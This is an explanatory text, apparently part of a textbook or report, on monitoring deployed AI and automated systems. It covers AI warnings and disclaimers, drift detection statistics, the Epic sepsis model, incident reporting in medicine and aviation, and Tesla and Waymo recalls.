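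A defender of the laws could reply that people in committed relationships with chatbots are not typical users. A child or a confused elderly person may forget what the chatbot is. A reminder after three hours also interrupts a long session, which may help even if the user learns nothing from it. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts, and they want researchers to find out when to send them and when to pause them, for instance during an emotional conversation.

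The evidence can't settle the disagreement, because the studies that UW-Milwaukee describes are about how people become attached to chatbots, and none of them compared users who got reminders with similar users who didn't. A company could run that comparison by randomly varying the timing or wording of its reminders within the law and asking users about loneliness and distress some weeks later. Suicides are too rare for such a trial to detect a change in their number, so the company would need to monitor signs of crisis closely and stop the trial early if they increased.

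### Alerts that demand action

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. If the driver seems inattentive, the car issues increasingly urgent alerts. Investigators of the Williston crash found that the design did too little to keep drivers attentive.

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, later investigated a larger set of Autopilot crashes. It found that the system's measures for keeping drivers engaged were too weak given its strong control of the car. In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its models with any version of Autopilot, about two million cars. The company acknowledged that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse and sent out a software update that included stronger alerts.

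Within months, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, citing 20 later crashes. According to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024), the agency also tested the software with the camera obscured and could find no difference between the old and new versions in when the warnings began. In May 2024, NHTSA (2024) wrote to Tesla asking for information on the recall's effectiveness.

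The update also included a more noticeable slowdown to alert drivers when Autopilot had switched off, but Fortune (2024) reports that this feature was off by default. The safety researcher Philip Koopman questioned how it could count as a remedy if nobody turned it on. The alert is meant for drivers who are not paying attention, and they are unlikely to look for it in a settings menu.

The 20 crashes show that the update did not eliminate the problem, but determining whether it helped would require the crash rate per mile driven on Autopilot before and after the recall. Tesla also changed other software after the recall, which makes a simple comparison harder to interpret. The camera test is more informative about the design because in one condition the new alerts came no sooner than the old ones.

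A supervisory alert has an advantage over a disclaimer because the system can act if the person does nothing. A car can slow down or prevent Autopilot from engaging on unsuitable roads, and the hospital's software can send an unanswered alarm to a second nurse. Safety then depends less on whether one person heeds the alert, which places the measure higher in the hierarchy of controls.

### Protecting users or shifting liability

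A company may post a warning to prevent harm, to have a defence if someone sues, or both. The warning may be a weaker defence than companies hope. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, even though the correct information was available elsewhere on the site. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. The decision was not based on a prominent warning that the chatbot could be wrong, so it leaves open how much such a warning would have helped the airline.

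Courts in several countries have penalised lawyers for filing documents with citations that AI had invented. The courts treated this as a failure to verify rather than an excusable fault in the tool. These rulings encourage lawyers to check citations, but they also mean that a provider's disclaimer can leave the responsibility with the user.

This division is reasonable when the user can easily check the answer. A lawyer can look up a case in minutes and has the training to read it. But the participants in the puzzle study who saw only the model's original messages had no way to tell right moves from wrong ones. On the medical questions, people with no uncertainty display could search the web, yet they accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. Telling such users to check important information makes them responsible for something many of them can't do.

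Companies also have reasons to prefer the least effective warning. A general warning in small print drives away few customers and gives the company something to cite in court, while a flag on a particular answer may put people off and amounts to an admission that the company knew of the weakness. Dropping disclaimers from medical answers while keeping a general warning on the website would fit this incentive, but would not prove that a company acted on it.

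A company can measure whether a warning protects people by counting how often users catch wrong answers with and without it. If the hospital posts its notice about beta blockers but gives the nurses no time for extra examinations, the notice will probably prevent few deaths. If a patient then dies, the hospital will still have the notice on record as proof that it told the nurse.

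## Measuring whether a running system has become worse

The hospital's warning about beta blockers relies on an audit of past records. The model may have become worse since then, even if nobody has changed its code. Ongoing evaluation is meant to detect such a decline before it harms many patients.

### How a system declines without being altered

A common cause of worsening performance is drift, a change over time in a system's inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three forms. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the correct answers stays the same, as when a hospital opens a ward for the elderly and its model scores many more patients over 80. In label shift, an outcome becomes more or less common, as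 flu does each winter, but the patients who have it look the same as before. In concept drift, the same inputs start to go with different outcomes.

Real changes often combine a change in inputs with concept drift. If doctors begin to prescribe beta blockers to many more patients, pulses on the wards slow down, which is a change in inputs. A normal pulse also becomes weaker evidence that a patient isn't bleeding, which is concept drift. For a model that also used each patient's list of drugs, only the inputs would change, because the list would show which patients' pulses are less reliable evidence.

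Many changes in a system's data do not harm its performance. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the hospital starts to admit more young adults, the model may do as well as before, because it learned from many such patients and their risk is easy to predict. A much older population could make its predictions worse. So could a new microbe that is unusually severe in children, even though the patients' ages would not change.

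People's responses to the output matter too. Nurses who become complacent may stop catching the model's misses. Nurses may also treat flagged patients so promptly that the predicted emergency never happens, which distorts the measurement.

### The monitoring loop

At the hospital, ongoing evaluation would repeat seven steps:

1. **Log.** The software stores every score with its time, its inputs and the version of the model.
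2. **Sample.** The hospital picks patients at random, including patients with low scores.
3. **Label.** As in an audit, a doctor who can't see the scores judges whether each patient deteriorated. This verdict is the label, the correct answer for the case.
4. **Compute.** The hospital calculates a measure such as sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients whom the model flagged.
5. **Compare.** It sets the result against a baseline from the same wards, using the same definition of deterioration.
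6. **Raise an alarm.** A rule chosen in advance decides when the gap is too large.
7. **Investigate.** Staff look for the cause and decide whether to repair a data feed, retrain the model or switch it off.

The hospital can't tell from an alarm alone which of these to do. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of an algorithm that the US Veterans Health Administration uses, shows one way to trace a cause. The researchers measured how much each input had changed between the first and last year and how strongly the algorithm relied on it. They then retrained the algorithm without the suspect inputs and calculated the drift again.

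Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after release. They describe current monitoring as largely manual and sporadic, and point out that a system's average performance can hide a decline in one group of patients.

### How long it takes to detect a decline

Suppose the model's sensitivity was 90% when the hospital installed it, and the hospital wants to know if it falls to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The standard formula for the number of true cases, meaning patients who really deteriorate, is:

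*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

The 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The hospital would raise the alarm if the model missed 12 or more of the 69 patients, when about seven would be normal.

If 2% of patients deteriorate, the hospital must label about 3,450 patients to find 69 true cases. At 50 patients a day, this takes 69 days. The required time depends heavily on the size of the fall:

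| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | True cases needed | Patients to label | Days at 50 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 80% | 69 | 3,450 | 69 |
| 85% | 253 | 12,650 | 253 |

During the 69 days, a model with 80% sensitivity would miss about seven more patients than it would have at 90%. A decline confined to one group takes longer to detect. If patients on beta blockers make up a fifth of the true cases, the hospital needs 345 days to detect the same fall among them. These figures assume the 90% baseline is exact. If it came from a small study, detecting the fall would take more cases and more days.

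### Late and missing labels

The example assumes that the label arrives immediately. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), labels take several days to arrive for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and sometimes years for medical predictions. A monitor that needs labels can't raise an alarm until they arrive.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) illustrates how late labels can delay or prevent the detection of a decline. In its simulation, a model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. With instant labels, the alarm went off shortly after the decline began. With labels a week late, it went off later, and with the delays typical of mental-health outcomes, it did not go off before the simulation ended.

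One remedy is to use an earlier outcome as a stand-in. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests that a hospital with a model for 30-day survival could monitor how well it predicts 5-day survival. This cuts the wait by 25 days, but the model could get worse at predicting later deaths while still predicting 5-day survival equally well.

Another remedy is to estimate accuracy from the model's own probabilities. If the model flags 100 patients and gives each a 30% risk, about 30 of the alerts should be right. This estimate needs no labels, but it assumes that patients with a 30% score still deteriorate 30% of the time, which stops being true under concept drift. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* notes that such estimates then typically overstate the model's accuracy.

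Some cases never get a correct label. For example, a patient who goes home and dies there may not appear in the hospital's records as a missed case. If the hospital labels only patients who triggered an alert, it can measure false alarms but not misses, so the sample must also include patients with low scores.

### Comparing inputs

A hospital can compare inputs immediately, without waiting for any outcome. Banks have long done this for credit scores with the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides people into categories and compares each category's current share *O* with its original share *E*:

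PSI = Σ (*O* − *E*) × ln(*O* ÷ *E*)

For example, suppose that half of the patients were under 65 when the hospital installed the model, 30% were 65 to 79, and 20% were 80 or over. Now the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The middle group contributes nothing, and the index is:

(0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.5) + (0.3 − 0.2) × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 0.06

The usual rule of thumb is that a value below 0.10 needs no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean rebuilding the model. The hospital would therefore take no action under this rule, because its value is below 0.10 even though the share of patients over 80 has grown by half.

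Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace these cutoffs to a 1994 work on credit scoring and call them arbitrary because they ignore sample size. In a simulation with ten categories and only 50 people, the index passed 0.25 about 24% of the time although nothing had changed, which is a clear fault. With 500 people and a moderate real shift, it passed 0.25 only 0.03% of the time. This second result is more debatable, since the true index in that simulation was 0.10, and a user who wants to rebuild only above 0.25 would not want an alarm. Potgieter and colleagues propose that users decide in advance how large a shift they can tolerate, such as five percentage points in any category, and then adjust the cutoff to the sample size.

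A better cutoff still can't show whether a shift matters. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* followed emergency patients from 2018 to 2023. The index for the patient's presenting complaint exceeded 0.25 in all but one quarter, so an alarm set at that level would give staff little guidance about when to act. The patients' mean age rose by 1.7 years over the same period, but the index for age stayed below 0.02.

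Input checks can also miss real harm. In the simulation where precision fell below 0.70, the researchers monitored 22 inputs with a related distance measure. Alerts appeared sporadically from the start, as expected by chance with so many inputs, and did not follow the actual drift. The review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) also warns that shifts in inputs may not affect performance. Input checks are most useful for finding broken data feeds, such as when a ward's pulse readings all become zero, and for suggesting where to collect labels first.

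### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

The 69-case calculation assumes a single test at the end. A hospital will want to look more often, but each look gives chance another opportunity to produce an alarming result. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* gives the probabilities of at least one false alarm when researchers repeatedly apply an ordinary 5% test to accumulating data:

| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm |
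|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

A hospital that tested every week would run 100 tests in about two years. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the hospital tested each week's data separately instead of adding them to the earlier data, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. Staff would learn to ignore the alarms, as doctors do with alerts from prescribing software.

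Medical trials solve this by making each test stricter. James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* gives an example in which testing the data ten times at a threshold of 1.07% keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. But a hospital may run its model for years, far longer than a trial with a planned end. If it crudely applied this correction to thousands of tests, the threshold would be so strict that they would detect little.

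### Tests for continuous checking

One family of methods treats monitoring as a bet. Prinster and colleagues describe a bettor who starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true and the odds are fair, she can't expect to make money. The chance that her wealth *M* ever reaches *c* times its starting value is at most 1 ÷ *c*, however often anyone checks:

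P(*M* ever reaches *c*) ≤ 1 ÷ *c*

In a simple version for the hospital, a bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the model now misses more than 10% of true cases. Her wealth doubles with every miss and falls to eight-ninths of its value with every case the model catches. At a miss rate of 10%, her average return is zero, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. If the alarm goes off when her wealth reaches 20, the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 5%. Five misses in a row at the start would set it off, since 2^5 = 32.

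If sensitivity falls to 80% on the day monitoring begins, the alarm goes off after roughly 75 true cases on average, about as many as the 69 that the single test requires. If sensitivity falls to 50%, the alarm goes off after about a dozen cases, while the single test still requires all 69.

The weakness of this bet is that a long good period uses up the money. After a year with one true case a day and a 10% miss rate, the bettor would typically have about a millionth of a unit left, and a later decline would have to make up that loss before the alarm could go off. A cumulative-sum chart, which factories used long before hospitals did, avoids the problem by never going below zero:

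*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

Here *x* is 1 if the model misses a true case and 0 if it catches one, and *k* lies between the acceptable and unacceptable miss rates. If *k* is 0.15, for instance, each miss adds 0.85 to the sum and each catch subtracts 0.15. If the model catches a case, misses one, catches two and misses two, the sum goes 0, 0.85, 0.70, 0.55, 1.40 and 2.25. At a miss rate of 10% the sum tends to drift back to zero, and at 20% it tends to climb. The alarm goes off when the sum passes a set level.

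The chart can detect a decline whenever it starts, but it will eventually give a false alarm even if nothing changes. A higher alarm threshold makes false alarms rarer but also delays detection. The hospital can choose the threshold by running the chart on thousands of simulated years in which the miss rate stays at 10% and counting the alarms.

All of these methods can ignore changes that are too small to matter. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, calculate a lower bound on the current error rate that stays valid under constant checking. They raise an alarm only when:

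lower bound on current error > upper bound on original error + tolerance

They tried the rule on a model that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Of the distortions they tested, only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest change to a person. A test that only detected altered images could have raised an alarm for every distortion.

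Prinster and colleagues' method also helps diagnose what has changed. It adapts to mild changes in inputs and runs a second monitor that tracks only the inputs. If the main alarm goes off but the second monitor detects nothing, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. The main alarm needs labels, as does Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule, so neither method avoids the delay of waiting for them.

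### When a successful alert looks wrong

A good model can look bad because people act on its warnings. If 100 patients would deteriorate without extra care and the model flags 90 of them, its true sensitivity is 90%. But if nurses examine the flagged patients early and prevent some of the emergencies, those emergencies never appear in the records.

| | Nobody acts | Nurses prevent 45 emergencies | Nurses prevent 80 emergencies |
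|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 90 | 45 | 10 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 90% | 82% | 50% |

The model looks worse as the nurses save more patients. A hospital that trusted the last column might switch off a system that was preventing 80 emergencies. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports the same effect in simulations. When alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, apparent sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value, and the apparent share of correct alerts was off by about 65%.

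The cleanest remedy is to withhold alerts from a few randomly chosen patients and measure the model on them. This becomes hard to justify once the alerts are part of normal care, because those patients may be harmed. Tracking the hospital's total number of emergencies is safer, but the result is hard to interpret because the total also depends on the season, staffing and whether nurses trust the alerts.

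Ansari and colleagues instead add the prevented cases back in. In counts, their correction amounts to:

sensitivity = 1 − missed cases ÷ (observed cases + prevented cases)

For the middle column, this gives 1 − 10 ÷ (55 + 45), or 90%. Nobody observes the 45 prevented cases, so the hospital has to estimate their number from how many more patients now receive treatment and how well the treatment works. If doctors treat sicker patients more often for reasons missing from the records, the estimate will be wrong. The correction worked well in simulations, but it handles only one prediction per patient or hospital stay, and the deterioration model produces a new score every fifteen minutes.

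Alerts can also make the model look better than it is. If the hospital counts an emergency transfer to intensive care as deterioration, and an alert makes a cautious doctor transfer a patient who would have been fine, the false alarm is recorded as a correct prediction.

### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that predicts sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them.

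The researchers measured the score's area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. The model achieved 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases, yet it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis.

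Drift is an unlikely explanation, because the test began in the year the model was released. Part of the gap came from how sepsis was labelled. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which was not the clinically meaningful definition. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could give patients high scores because a doctor already suspected an infection.

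Later studies confirmed that the first version's performance was weak on average and varied greatly between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and obtained an AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results at individual sites ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

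In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems. It outperformed the first version at all four. For comparison, the researchers set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

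| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Share of alerted patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught at most 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer. Each hospital therefore needs its own threshold and baseline. This also limits how far hospitals can pool their cases to detect a decline sooner.

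The result also depends on the measure chosen. The AUCs in the table are for whole visits. When Wong and colleagues tested whether a given score predicted sepsis within the next four hours, the AUCs dropped to between 0.75 and 0.86. Over a twelve-hour horizon, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case. At Michigan, the test left out 30% of sepsis cases because the patients met the criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available and the model could give a reliable score.

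Alerts may have inflated these results, because the study counted sepsis only in patients who received cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. Wong and colleagues think a large bias is unlikely because sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels and the hospitals had already used alerts from the first version. The data came from just after installation, so they provide a baseline but can't show whether the model's performance later declined. According to Epic, 731 hospitals used the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

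### Auditing as a continuous test

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes treating auditing as "monitoring constraint violations under uncertainty". The auditor would turn each requirement into a measurable limit, continuously estimate the risk that the system breaks it, and trigger action when that risk becomes too high, instead of producing a yearly report. The findings would guide changes to the model.

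The hospital could set a 20% limit on missed cases, for all patients and separately for those on beta blockers, and run a sequential test for each group. This would cover the time between yearly audits and give the auditor a known false-alarm rate. It would also make it harder for the hospital to improve its result by preparing for a visit. Someone independent would still have to check the labels, because the hospital could make its model look better by recording fewer deteriorations.

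The proposal is a research agenda, and Vadlamani and colleagues acknowledge large gaps in it. Labels may be late or missing. When a person acts on the model's output, it is hard to separate the model's errors from the person's. A company may also have to correct a running system quickly, with no time to retrain it fully.

The hardest problem is choosing the limits. Vadlamani and colleagues use the example of COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often. The developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated across groups, meaning that a given score implied a similar risk of reoffending for each. An invented example with 100 people in each group shows how two such criteria can conflict:

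| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People the software flags | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged people who don't reoffend | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flagged people who don't reoffend | 20% | 20% |
| Share of non-reoffenders whom the software flags | 20% | 5% |

A monitor that compares the groups on the fourth row would never find a violation, while one that compares them on the last row would raise an alarm as soon as it had enough data. Both would be statistically correct, so more data can't settle which kind of equality the courts should require.

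Setting a limit means judging how much harm is acceptable, even when everyone can measure whether the limit has been crossed. If the hospital has one true case a day and lets sensitivity fall from 90% to 80% before anyone must act, it accepts up to about 36 more missed patients a year. A provider has reason to prefer a lenient limit, and a hospital with few spare nurses may prefer one too. Vadlamani and colleagues would count an audit as a success if its findings lead to a model that passes it. A lenient limit makes that success easy, so who sets the limit matters to patients as much as how well the hospital tests the system.

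## Incident reports and surveillance in medicine and transport

Some harms are too rare for any one hospital to notice. If the deterioration model contributes to the death of one patient in 10,000, a hospital that treats 50 new patients a day will have about two such deaths a year, and its staff may put both down to bad luck. A hundred such hospitals would have about 180 a year, but someone has to combine their cases to see the pattern.

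Regulators use incident reports and systematic surveillance to detect harm from products in use. An incident report is a record, filed by a user, company or authority, of harm or near-harm involving a product. People file one only when they suspect the product and take the trouble to report it. Systematic surveillance searches records kept for other reasons, such as insurance claims, so it can find harm that nobody suspected.

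### Why a count of reports is not a rate

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = uses × harm rate × share of harms that people report

A regulator usually knows the number of reports and little else. Two invented products show how far this can mislead:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Harm rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Harms | 100 | 100 |
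| Share reported | 10% | 5% |
| Reports | 10 | 5 |

Product B is ten times as dangerous but has half as many reports. Similarly, a rise in reports can mean that a product has become more harmful, that more people use it, or that a news story has prompted people to report.

Sales figures can help estimate how many adverse reactions go unreported. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) did this for two kinds of eye drop. It compared voluntary reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with the reactions that an active study found per 10,000 daily doses used. Few products have an active study for comparison, and sales overstate use because people don't use every dose they buy.

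Analysts can also look at the mix of reports instead of the total. Suppose 4% of the reports about a drug concern liver injury, compared with 1% of the reports about all other drugs. The ratio of 4 suggests a link between the drug and liver injury. Neither the number of users nor a general reluctance to report affects this ratio, because each changes reports of every kind by the same proportion. The method fails if publicity about liver injury makes doctors more likely to report that reaction than others.

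### How much goes unreported

The most cited estimate for medicines comes from Hazell and Shakir, who reviewed 37 studies. According to *Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance*, the median study found that 94% of adverse reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Each report therefore represents about 17 reactions at the median, about six at 82% and 50 at 98%. Because of this range, a regulator can't work out the true number of reactions by multiplying the reports by a standard factor.

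Serious reactions are also underreported, at a median rate of 95%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. Of 674 cases over six years, only 4% reached the national reporting programme. At one Australian centre, by contrast, staff had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions to drugs. Differences in raw counts between two such places would reflect reporting habits more than the safety of their medicines.

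People leave out minor reactions such as headaches because they seem trivial, and well-known reactions because everyone expects them. They also fail to report reactions that they don't realise the drug caused. This is the most serious gap, because nobody expects a new hazard.

### What surveillance of medicines has found

Despite these gaps, regulators keep finding hazards in drugs that passed their trials. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, 71 of them (32%) had had at least one safety event, which the researchers defined as a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning or an FDA safety communication. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. For the affected drugs, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, and for a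 quarter of them it was more than six years.

Those times run until the FDA acted, so they include the time it spent weighing the evidence after the first suspicion. They also don't imply that the trials were careless, because even a trial with 3,000 patients will usually miss a harm that affects 1 in 10,000.

Events were 2.2 times as frequent for drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early evidence of benefit, and 1.9 times as frequent for drugs approved just before a regulatory deadline. But drugs reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest, so speed itself is unlikely to be the cause. Reviews may be quick when the evidence is clear, and reviewers who decide at the deadline may still have doubts.

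*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020, of which 36 (69%) had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. That is a higher share than Downing and colleagues found in older data, but it includes additions to the ordinary warnings on drug labels, which they did not count. Thirty-three drugs had such additions, six had a new boxed warning, and two left the market over safety.

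Some hazards take much longer to appear. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an earlier study in which only half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction. In that study, a drug's estimated chance of receiving a new boxed warning or being withdrawn was 20% over 25 years.

### Searching records instead of waiting for reports

The painkiller Vioxx left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. It had been on sale for years despite concerns about its side effects, according to *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes*. Congress responded in 2007 by ordering the FDA to build a national system for finding such risks in health records. The FDA launched the Sentinel Initiative in 2008. It moved gradually from a pilot to the full system in September 2014, according to *Application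 of implementation science framework to develop and adopt regulatory science*.

Sentinel has relied mainly on insurance claims, which record diagnoses, treatments and dates. An analyst can identify everyone who started a drug, find similar patients who started a different one, and count the heart attacks in both groups. Unlike voluntary reports, claims show how many people used the drug, and the method does not depend on a doctor suspecting that the drug caused harm.

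A calculation shows why this matters for a drug like Vioxx. Suppose 1% of a group of arthritis patients would have a heart attack in a year anyway, and a drug raises this to 1.5%. A doctor whose patient has a heart attack has little reason to blame the pill, since most of these heart attacks would have happened without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, an analyst needs this many patients in each group:

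7.84 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.015 × 0.985) ÷ (0.015 − 0.01)² ≈ 7,700

Few trials are that large, but a national claims database can contain that many users within months of a popular drug's launch. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, by contrast, is so rare and distinctive that a few good reports can signal a problem, while a claims search might find too few cases to analyse.

| | Voluntary reports | Searched records |
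|---|---|---|
| Detects well | Rare, striking harms | Increases in common illnesses |
| Often misses | Harm that looks like ordinary illness | Harm that never leads to treatment |
| Number of users | Unknown | Known for the people covered |
| Main cause of delay | Someone must make the connection and write | Enough people must use the product |

The two sources work best together. According to *Five years of safety profile of bevacizumab*, FDA reviewers usually first notice a possible problem in the reports, may then test it in a large database such as Sentinel, and may go on to change the label, restrict the drug or, rarely, remove it from the market. Insurance claims contain little information about patients' test results or how ill they were, so a drug may appear harmful only because doctors gave it to sicker people. *Broadening the reach of the FDA Sentinel system* describes work to add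 electronic health records, which contain more clinical detail.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation has done more than medicine to make people willing to report incidents. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

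The US aviation regulator, the FAA, started a national reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA can't punish pilots, and it removes names before releasing anything. A pilot who reports within ten days also gets limited immunity. The FAA may still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine or suspend her if the breach was inadvertent and her first in five years. The immunity does not cover crimes or accidents.

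Immunity removes the penalty for confessing, and even gives a pilot a reason to report when she thinks a controller has noticed her mistake. Sending reports to an independent recipient makes the promise believable, because the regulator never receives the pilot's name and so can't misuse it. The scheme still produces counts rather than rates. It probably over-represents breaches that someone else might have seen, since pilots most want immunity for those.

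At the hospital, a nurse who overlooked a bleeding patient because her phone was silent has the same reason to keep quiet as the United crew's counterparts did. Her manager can discipline her, and the provider has a product to sell. She is more likely to write to an outside body that has no power to discipline her and no product to sell. That body could also notice that nurses in ten other hospitals had described the same thing.

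### AI in medical devices

American manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause them. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. These rules suit obvious failures, such as a pump that stops. When the deterioration model misses a patient on beta blockers, nothing breaks, and the patient just seems to have got worse without warning. The fault becomes visible only when someone compares many patients, as the auditor did.

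Boris Babic and colleagues reported in 2025 that a handful of products accounted for nearly all the adverse-event reports on AI devices in the FDA's records. Those products probably fail in ways people recognise, so the scarcity of reports on other products should not be taken as evidence that they are safe. In the same year, Branden Lee and colleagues found that many recalls of AI devices came within a year of authorisation, and that devices without reported clinical validation were more prone to recall. The early recalls suggest that gross faults are found quickly, but they reveal little about slow drift, which incident reports are badly suited to capture.

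Manufacturers can agree certain future updates with the FDA in advance, along with a plan for testing them. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including how to detect drift, but said the request was a basis for discussion, not new rules. Few AI devices come with a surveillance plan, so such measurement depends largely on hospitals and manufacturers choosing to do it.

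### Waymo and the school buses

Road safety regulators have a stronger tool for automated vehicles, because NHTSA has required companies since 2021 to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. When a driverless Waymo car struck a child near a school in California on 23 January 2026, Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later.

The order covers crashes, however, so it can miss a car that breaks the law without hitting anyone. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA first investigated Waymo's conduct around school buses in October 2025, after a camera outside the company's control filmed a Waymo car going around a stopped bus in Atlanta.

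NHTSA judged that earlier incidents like that one were very likely, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. Even one violation per million miles would have meant about 100 a year. The school district in Austin, Texas, then documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes one case in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo to ask whether it had complied with the district's request, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall.

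Waymo filed a recall report on 10 December 2025, covering 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a defect in which cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus would drive on before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. Waymo said every affected car had received new software by 17 November.

The violations continued. The NTSB, which investigated the Williston crash, is examining incidents involving school buses in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal review, covering 2,895 vehicles, of whether the recall had worked. It said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix.

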